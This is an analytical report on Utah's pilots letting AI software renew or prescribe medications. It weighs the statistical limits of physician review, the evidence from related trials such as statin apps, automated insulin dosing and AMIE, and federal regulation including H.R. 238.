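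The first row matters because a group of 250 renewals may include very few for a particular drug. If 20 of them are for prednisone, finding no errors rules out only error rates above 14% for that drug. The 1.2% limit applies to the mix of drugs that patients happened to request. To apply it to a single drug, Utah would have to assume that the software handles prednisone about as well as allergy pills, and nothing in the results supports that assumption.

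The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limit for 250 clean renewals doubles to about 2.4%.

The value of the early results also depends on the software staying the same. Schedule B provides for regular updates to the clinical guidelines and safety settings, but it doesn't require Doctronic to repeat any of the physician review afterwards. If the company tunes the software to escalate less after phase one, the 250 clean renewals will have come from a more cautious version than the one patients are using. TechTarget quotes Mello, the Stanford law professor, on a related worry that vendors can substantially change a tool already in use without the scrutiny it received at the start. Utah could require a new round of full review whenever Doctronic changes the rules for escalation.

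### What a monthly sample can catch

In phase three, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the software makes ten serious errors in a month, and physicians recognize every error they see. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing each error, so it would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

| Serious errors in the month | Chance that a 5% sample catches at least one | Chance that a 10% sample catches at least one |
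|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

The sample is therefore good at detecting a sudden, widespread failure, such as an update that stops the software from checking for interactions, but poor at detecting a few errors a month. Repeated sampling helps. If the software made ten errors a month, a 5% sample would have a 79% chance of finding at least one within three months, by which time the software would have made 30.

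Finding one error also may not reveal a pattern, because a reviewer could reasonably take it for an isolated mistake. If there are ten errors in a month, a 5% sample would include two or more of them only 9% of the time, and a 10% sample 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, physicians would need to review about 26% of renewals.

Utah could find more errors with the same number of reviews by choosing which renewals to check. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs such as apixaban, and eight of the ten errors are among them. Reviewing a random 10% of renewals would find one error on average, while reviewing all 100 high-risk renewals would take the same time and find eight. That would miss the two errors among the other drugs, so Utah should also keep reviewing a small random sample.

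Reviewing a sample of renewals after the fact can show that the software needs correcting, but it protects an individual patient only if a physician reviews their case soon enough to prevent harm. For the 90–95% of patients whose renewals aren't reviewed, the safeguards are the software, the pharmacist and the patient's own request for a doctor.

### The 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic supported its application to the state with a study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. Its authors include Pavelle and Oskowitz, who run the company. The study compared Doctronic's AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, experts judged that the AI did better in 36.1% of cases. The application reports no clinical hallucinations, meaning the AI invented no medical facts.

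The 99.2% figure comes from urgent care, which is a different task from renewal, so it doesn't directly measure how safely the AI renews prescriptions. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and the AI has to work out the cause and suggest a treatment. A renewal patient may have no complaint and may not feel the change that matters. For example, an AI that is excellent at recognizing throat infections could still renew metformin for someone whose kidneys have failed.

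The two percentages also suggest that the study used a fairly loose standard for matching treatment plans. The plans matched in 496 cases, but the diagnoses matched in only about 405, so in at least about 90 cases the AI and the clinician favored different diagnoses and still had matching plans. This is plausible in urgent care, where rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many minor illnesses. A loose match is much less reassuring for renewals, where the whole decision may be whether to prescribe 5 mg or 2.5 mg of apixaban.

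Like the pilot, the study measured agreement, not patient outcomes. It found no hallucinations in 500 visits, which is encouraging, but by the same calculation as before, that rules out only rates above about 0.6%. The study gave Utah a reason to test the software on renewals under supervision, but it can't substitute for the results of that test.

### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after launch. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, also described physicians approving every recommendation. This is modest evidence because Origo was reporting from a distance, but it fits the other accounts. None of them mentions a medication group that has reached phase two.

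The medical board has become more involved since it called for the pilot's suspension in April. It unanimously ratified its letter at a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record a discussion with the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose representative explained that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use. Phases two and three would go beyond that guidance. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, but the office still decides whether to begin phase two.

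It isn't clear whether the pilot continued after October 2026. The agreement's 12 months ended around 24 October. Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days earlier, and the office had to decide before the agreement expired. The FAQ leaves any continuation to the office and doesn't announce one. On 4 November, HealthDay wrote that the state had kept the program after the board's protest, but it credits articles from 5 and 6 October, before the original term ended, so it doesn't show that the agreement was extended. If the agreement wasn't extended, Doctronic lost its protection from enforcement, and its software could no longer lawfully authorize renewals.

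If the agreement ended on schedule, Doctronic must give the office a final written report within 30 days, including any harm to patients, lawsuits and complaints. The office must also report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year on its findings, the agreements in place and any laws it recommends. The annual report is public, so it should at least show whether Doctronic's agreement is still in force. To show whether phase two is justified, it would also need to give the number of renewals for each drug, the number that physicians stopped and why, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

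## Letting software start drugs or adjust doses

Utah let other software start patients on drugs before Doctronic had finished phase one. Nolla Health, a New York company, opened its acne pilot on 5 October 2026, when physicians still seemed to be approving every Doctronic renewal.

The Doctronic agreement forbids the software to start a drug or adjust a dose, but these tasks require different information, so a program could do one well and the other badly. A prescriber who starts a drug must diagnose the patient, decide whether to treat the condition and choose among several drugs. The worst mistake is to treat the wrong disease. A prescriber who adjusts a dose mainly needs to know how the patient has responded so far, and makes mistakes when that information is false, late or missing.

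### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Nolla's pilot is for Utah adults with mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software then scores the acne and recommends a treatment. HealthDay reports that it can choose from eight creams and gels. Custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month on top of the subscription, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

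The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of the permitted drugs. The software may not order oral drugs, including hormones and isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have a contraindication or organ impairment. It must do the same for anyone who scores above 3.5 on the Investigator's Global Assessment, which rates acne from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system as an exclusion.

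The usual side effects of these drugs are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and usually relieve by stopping the cream. The FDA approved adapalene, an acne drug related to tretinoin, for over-the-counter sale in 2016, and Dermatology Times reports that it has since approved a gel that combines adapalene with benzoyl peroxide for anyone aged 12 or older. Nolla's software therefore has less new power over drugs than headlines about AI prescribing suggest.

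Diagnosis is the harder part, because rosacea, infected hair follicles and a rash from steroid creams can all look like acne in a photograph. Acne can also be a sign of a hormonal disorder, which the software could miss unless its questions covered irregular periods. Treating rosacea as acne usually leaves the patient with sore skin for a few weeks. If the software misdiagnosed chest pain as often, people would die, so a good record on acne would be poor evidence that AI can safely diagnose heart disease.

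Published accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions and how many patients the second stage includes. According to the state's FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, while HealthDay mentions only one. Both describe weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly checks of at least 10% after that. *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from 890 KDXU, instead describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. HealthDay puts 100 patients in the first stage and 400 in the second, but Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would have about 500.

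Two independent reviewers would improve on Doctronic's review, in which the second physician saw only disputed cases. Utah could compare how often two doctors agree with each other about acne to how often they agree with the software.

The FAQ also sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's published agreement lacks. Before physicians move to reviewing prescriptions afterwards, they must have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time, and the software must have missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". It isn't clear how a first stage of 100 patients could produce hundreds of cases. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The hard-stop record could be even less informative. If only five of the 100 patients had a condition that should have stopped the software, a system that misses 45% of such patients would still have about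 a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵). The FAQ says outside auditors will stress-test the guardrails, and they could do this much faster with invented patients.

Elsewhere in the FAQ, the office promises that where it authorizes diagnostic support, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". That is true only of the first stage, because in the second a patient could use a cream for several days before a physician looked at the case.

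Nolla checks on patients every week, and Fadul told KSL that those who don't get the results they want go to a clinician. This gives Utah a better chance of learning what happened to patients than Doctronic's pilot does. But acne creams often take two or three months to work, so the early check-ins will mostly detect irritation. If a serious reaction occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the FAQ says physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription.

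Most of the evidence before launch came from Nolla. Fadul said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of internal tests. Neither figure measures whether anyone's skin improved. Nolla is also sponsoring a study of AI medical interviewing, *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis (OSVDE) and Multi-Step Conversational Non-Inferiority (MSCNE)*, which is recruiting 30 clinicians, according to its registry entry.

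Nolla's contract with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), uses the same legal mechanism as Doctronic's. So it protects the company only while the software stays within its approved task, and injured patients can still sue. The 12 months begin when Nolla makes the service available and notifies the office, not when the parties sign.

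### Qualifying for a statin through a web application

Deciding whether to start a statin takes less visual judgment than treating acne, because the decision rests largely on numbers. In the TACTiC trial, people used a web application to find out whether they could take rosuvastatin, a statin, without seeing a doctor. They entered their cholesterol values, blood pressure, other drugs and personal details. Endocrinology Network's *Web app could improve statin therapy without need for clincian prescription* reports that the application followed the 2018 US cholesterol guidelines and used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The application then directed them to use the drug, ask a doctor or not use it.

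The application's assessment matched a clinician's for 90.7% of the 1,196 participants and differed for the other 9.3%, about 111 people. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the trial, reports that 98% of the participants who entered the six-month treatment phase used the drug correctly, and that their LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 35%. Serious medical events occurred in 27 participants, but the researchers attributed none of them to the drug.

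The fall in cholesterol is good evidence that people took the tablets, but much weaker evidence that they did better than they would have with a doctor, because the open-label trial, registered as *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)* (2021), had no comparison group. People who volunteer for such a trial may also enter their numbers more carefully than the public would. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin as Crestor, lists the trial among its own studies.

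PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* explains that regulators had turned down earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription because consumers might take them unnecessarily or unsafely. The application addresses part of that worry by refusing people who don't qualify. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology assisted approach shows success in pinpointing candidates for nonprescription statin therapy* describes an earlier study that found close agreement between consumers and clinicians about who should take the drug.

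TACTiC is the best evidence here that software can start a drug for a chronic condition, but it tested a narrow version of that task. The application offered one drug at one dose, 5 mg, so it never had to choose between treatments. The application also relied on a cholesterol test that someone else had to perform. A system that started patients on blood-pressure drugs would have to choose among several classes, and the wrong choice could injure a fetus or worsen asthma.

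The FDA created a legal route for such products in December 2024, when it finalized a rule on nonprescription drugs with an extra condition for use. The condition can be a questionnaire that the buyer must pass in an app, and nobody prescribes the drug. The FDA reviews the drug and the app together, which gives it far more control than it has over Utah's pilots.

### Conversational AI and treatment plans

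Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is meant to do much more of a doctor's job. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Google researchers gave 100 invented cases to AMIE and to 21 primary-care physicians. Actors played the patients over text chat. The cases ran over several visits, so the treatment plan had to change as symptoms and test results came in. One part of AMIE handled the conversation while another consulted clinical guidelines and drafted the plan.

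Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them. They judged AMIE's plans to be at least as good overall as the physicians', and more precise about treatments and tests. The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions based on US and British drug references. AMIE scored higher than the physicians on the harder questions, though both did better when they could look things up.

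This is impressive evidence about planning, because AMIE had to decide what to do next as well as name a disease. But the actors could recite a blood pressure from a script, even though a real patient may have no monitor. They also didn't take the drugs, so the plans couldn't harm or help anyone. Typing may have put the physicians at a disadvantage, since most normally talk to patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is closer to ordinary practice. Researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, followed 39,849 visits in which some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who still felt unwell later did not clearly differ between the two groups. The clinicians had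 examined the patients and could ignore the AI's advice, so the study supports using AI for a second opinion but provides little evidence about AI that prescribes alone.

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models for dangerous advice on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked a specialist for help. Models gave advice that could cause severe harm in up to 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test the patient needed. The best models did better than the generalist physicians in the study, and newer ones may do better still. Omissions are a particular danger for software that starts drugs, because a plan that lacks a needed kidney test can still look sensible to a hurried reviewer.

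### Insulin doses that software already sets

Software has been changing insulin doses for years without a doctor approving each change. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to replace it. Too little leads to high blood sugar and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. Many now use automated insulin delivery, which connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump.

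Control-IQ, one of these systems, gets a glucose reading every five minutes and predicts the level 30 minutes ahead. It increases the background flow of insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the prediction exceeds 180, the system can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour. In simplified form, the full correction is:

(predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

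The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. If the predicted glucose is 230, the target is 110 and the factor is 40, the full correction is 3 units. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units, to leave a margin for error. It also caps any automatic correction at 6 units.

Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a randomized trial published in 2019. For six months, 112 people used it and 56 used a sensor and pump without the automation. The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Nobody had severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed, which better dosing software could not have fixed.

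The bionic pancreas requires even less input from the clinician. It starts with only the patient's weight, then adapts its dosing to the sensor's glucose readings. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the main group using it and did not change with standard care. Severe low blood sugar was more common with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years against 10.8 with standard care. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too short to rule out a real increase.

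Most people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin don't need a pump. They may inject a long-acting insulin once a day and adjust the dose slowly. Under one simple rule, from the PREDICTIVE 303 study, the patient averages three fasting glucose readings, then adds 3 units if the average is above 110 mg/dL or subtracts 3 if it is below 80. Someone who takes 20 units and has readings of 142, 150 and 158 would move to 23.

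Patients often don't follow such rules without help. In a trial that Nayak and colleagues published in 2023, a voice assistant on a smart speaker asked 16 people for their readings and told them how much insulin to inject, while another 16 received standard care. The typical patient with the assistant reached the right dose in 15 days, while the typical patient with standard care hadn't reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. Glucose was under control in 13 patients with the assistant and four without. The trial was tiny, but the difference was large, and a bigger study also found a benefit. Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 181 patients to receive support from clinicians either with or without d-Nav, a handheld device that adjusts insulin doses. HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and by 0.3 without it, and low blood sugar was equally rare in both groups.

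In the voice-assistant trial, the conversational AI only collected the readings and passed on the dose, which came from a protocol that clinicians had chosen and could read. The trials of insulin software are therefore good evidence for letting a program follow a dosing rule, but not for letting a language model make up the dose.

### Which other drugs resemble insulin

These insulin systems work because glucose readings show the effect of each dose soon enough for the software to correct a mistake before it does much damage. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen insulin, and fixed limits prevent an enormous dose, whatever the software calculates. Nolla's acne software has limits on its drugs but no comparable measurement of their effect. The TACTiC application does use numerical measurements, but it offers only one dose.

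Some other long-term drugs share part of this pattern.

| Drug | What would guide the dose | How soon a change shows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots | Within about a week | New drugs and foods can alter the result |
| Lisinopril | Blood pressure | Two to four weeks | A home monitor can't measure potassium or kidney function |
| Levothyroxine | TSH | Six to eight weeks | The patient needs a laboratory test |
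| Atorvastatin | LDL cholesterol | One to three months | The patient needs a laboratory test |
| Sertraline | A questionnaire about symptoms | Four to six weeks | A manic or suicidal patient may give misleading answers |
| Apixaban | Age, weight and creatinine | No routine measure of response | The software can calculate the dose but can't see a slow bleed |

Warfarin is probably the closest to insulin, and clinics have used computers to dose it for decades. In 2008, Poller and colleagues reported a trial of about 13,000 patients in which either a computer program or experienced staff set the dose. The program kept INR in the target range more of the time than staff did at most clinics. Patients dosed by computer also had slightly fewer bleeds and clots, but the overall difference could have been due to chance.

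Doctronic may not renew warfarin or insulin, which is sensible because an old dose can be dangerous without a new measurement. But because these drugs require frequent measurements, they are suitable for dose adjustment by software. Sertraline is reasonable to renew but less suited to adjustment by software, which would have to rely on how the patient described their mood when raising the dose.

For blood pressure, the evidence comes from patients adjusting their own drugs. In the TASMIN-SR trial (2014), McManus and colleagues studied 552 British patients with high blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease or stroke. One group measured their blood pressure at home and increased their medication according to a plan agreed with their family doctor. After a year, their systolic pressure (the upper number) was 9.2 mmHg lower than in the group receiving usual care. Software could follow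 such a plan, but for lisinopril it should also require a test of potassium and kidney function soon after each increase.

The woman on apixaban who turns 80 and weighs 58 kg needs her dose set by the rule on the label, not by a trial of several doses. Software with her age, weight and creatinine could apply that rule exactly, and would be safer if it could order 2.5 mg. Under the ban on treatment changes, it can only renew 5 mg or wait for a physician, even when it could calculate that 5 mg is wrong.

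### The argument over wider authority

The strongest reason to give software more authority is that renewals can't fix therapeutic inertia. A patient whose blood pressure has been 150/92 for three months may need 20 mg of lisinopril, but may give up at any handover to a physician. The problem will grow if Doctronic expands its list of drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company hopes to add GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Patients usually start these at a low dose and increase it about once a month. Software that could only renew the current dose would have to pass the patient to a physician for each increase.

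Supporters also cite a shortage of clinicians. Nolla claims that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that people are dissatisfied with long waits and high prices. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told AP that he imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients while AI orders tests and analyzes the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argues that AI has spread quickly in software development because that field has few rules, and that older regulations are delaying similar gains in healthcare.

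This argument is strongest when the software can provide all the care a patient needs. Someone with mild acne in a county without a dermatologist may need only a cream. Someone who might have heart failure needs a person to listen to their lungs and arrange an ultrasound, so a faster prescription would do little to relieve the shortage and might hide the need for an examination. Software development is also a poor comparison, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

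Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI, told AP that resistance comes mainly from doctors' and other health workers' fears for their jobs. Some doctors may have that motive, and the companies have money at stake too, but neither affects whether software can detect a bleeding ulcer.

Doctors' medical objections are more serious. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practicing on its own should have to meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubts it can. The standard should be higher for starting a drug than for renewing one because the patient's records may be incomplete. A patient who has taken lisinopril for five years can usually tolerate it. A new patient may have had severe facial swelling from a related drug ten years ago and forgotten its name. If the software doesn't have the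 old record, it could start the same type of drug again.

Supporters can reply that doctors also miss such things, and that software would ask about swelling every time. That is a fair reply if patients answer accurately. But a patient may not remember, and an AI without an examination or records has fewer ways to find out than a doctor with both.

Software also repeats its mistakes. If a program read 128 pounds as 128 kilograms, it would put the 58 kg woman on apixaban far above the 60 kg limit, and it would make the same error for every small patient whose scale reports pounds. A thousand doctors would be unlikely to make that mistake in the same week. But correcting the program once would protect all of its future patients, and would be faster than retraining a thousand doctors. Whether that advantage outweighs the risk of repeated errors depends on how quickly someone notices them, so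 a company should release each new dosing rule to a few patients first and compare their results with what physicians would have ordered. Dose caps also help by limiting the harm to each patient, but they don't limit the number of patients harmed.

Nobody knows who would pay for such an error. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that courts haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which makes payment more likely if a patient wins but doesn't establish what the patient has to prove. Wider authority might make some cases simpler, because a company whose software made the diagnosis and picked the drug couldn't blame the doctor who first wrote the prescription, as it can when the software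 only renews a bad one.

### The FDA and H.R. 238

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed both Control-IQ and d-Nav before companies could sell them in the United States. Utah's prescribing pilots have relied on the state instead of the FDA. An FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency has not authorized any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

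Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. It exempts some software that advises health professionals on clinical decisions, but only if they can independently check the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so it seems not to cover Nolla's system, which analyzes photographs of the face. Doctronic has a better argument for the exemption while a physician approves each renewal. That argument would be much weaker in phase two, when the software would send orders to the pharmacy by itself.

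The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the companies need federal authorization. The FDA can decide not to enforce its rules, and AP reports that the agency has signaled a hands-off approach. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* describes the FDA's own experiment, TEMPO, in which up to 40 manufacturers may offer participants in ACCESS, a federal payment model, digital health devices without the usual authorization.

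Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, so the physician's name on each of Utah's orders matters under federal law too.

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change that rule. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025. It would let AI count as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorizes the technology to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the technology.

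Quarles suggests that the bill could displace state programs such as Utah's, but also notes that the bill depends on state authorization, so a state that refused to let AI prescribe would keep its ban. Utah's pilots might lack both the state and the federal authorization that the bill requires. Utah permitted them through temporary agreements, which a court might not accept as a statute that authorizes AI to prescribe a particular drug. The FDA's statement to AP suggests that neither company has federal authorization. The bill would create a permanent legal path for AI prescribers, but with stricter requirements than Utah has now.

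AP reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute. Such laws could meet the first condition. H.R. 238 does not distinguish between renewing a drug, starting one and changing its dose, so a state legislature or the FDA would have to make that distinction. If H.R. 238 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

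### Whether renewals are a good first step

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it began with renewals because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. That was reasonable, because renewals let the state test whether the software can identify patients, send orders to pharmacies and hand difficult cases to a physician. Any system that started drugs or changed doses would also need to do these things, and it is better to discover a fault while renewing a statin for a patient who is already doing well on it.

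Success with renewals is weak evidence that the software could safely start drugs or adjust doses, partly because patients who react badly to a drug rarely ask for a renewal. The reviewing physicians also decide only whether to continue a prescription, so even 30,000 perfect renewals would show almost nothing about whether the software would have chosen the right drug or dose.

Utah hasn't required other companies to succeed at renewals first. It approved Nolla on separate evidence about acne, which was the right kind of evidence, though much of it came from the company. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician, called Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He told AP that the state should have required data on renewals before Doctronic launched. Requiring data is even more reasonable before letting software start drugs or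 change doses, because the software would be exposing patients to something new.

Doctronic's pilot could produce some of that data without giving the software any more power. The software escalated 28% of requests in the early results, and these are the cases most likely to need a different treatment. Before the physician decides, the software could record whether it would keep, raise or lower the dose, switch the drug or stop it, with its answer hidden until the physician has chosen a treatment. Utah could then compare the two answers and follow up with the patients to see how they did. If the software had recommended doubling lisinopril for patients who turned out to have failing kidneys, its recommendation would not have affected their treatment.

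If those results were good, the next test should be a randomized trial with a single type of drug, and blood pressure drugs would be a sensible place to begin. Patients would need a home monitor and a recent kidney test, and a physician would write the dosing plan in advance. Software would adjust doses within that plan for half the patients, and the other half would get usual care. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a trial of about 280 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mmHg difference between the groups. That would be far too few patients to measure rare injuries, so physicians would still have to check potassium and kidney function. Utah would also need to follow many more patients before letting the software change doses on its own.
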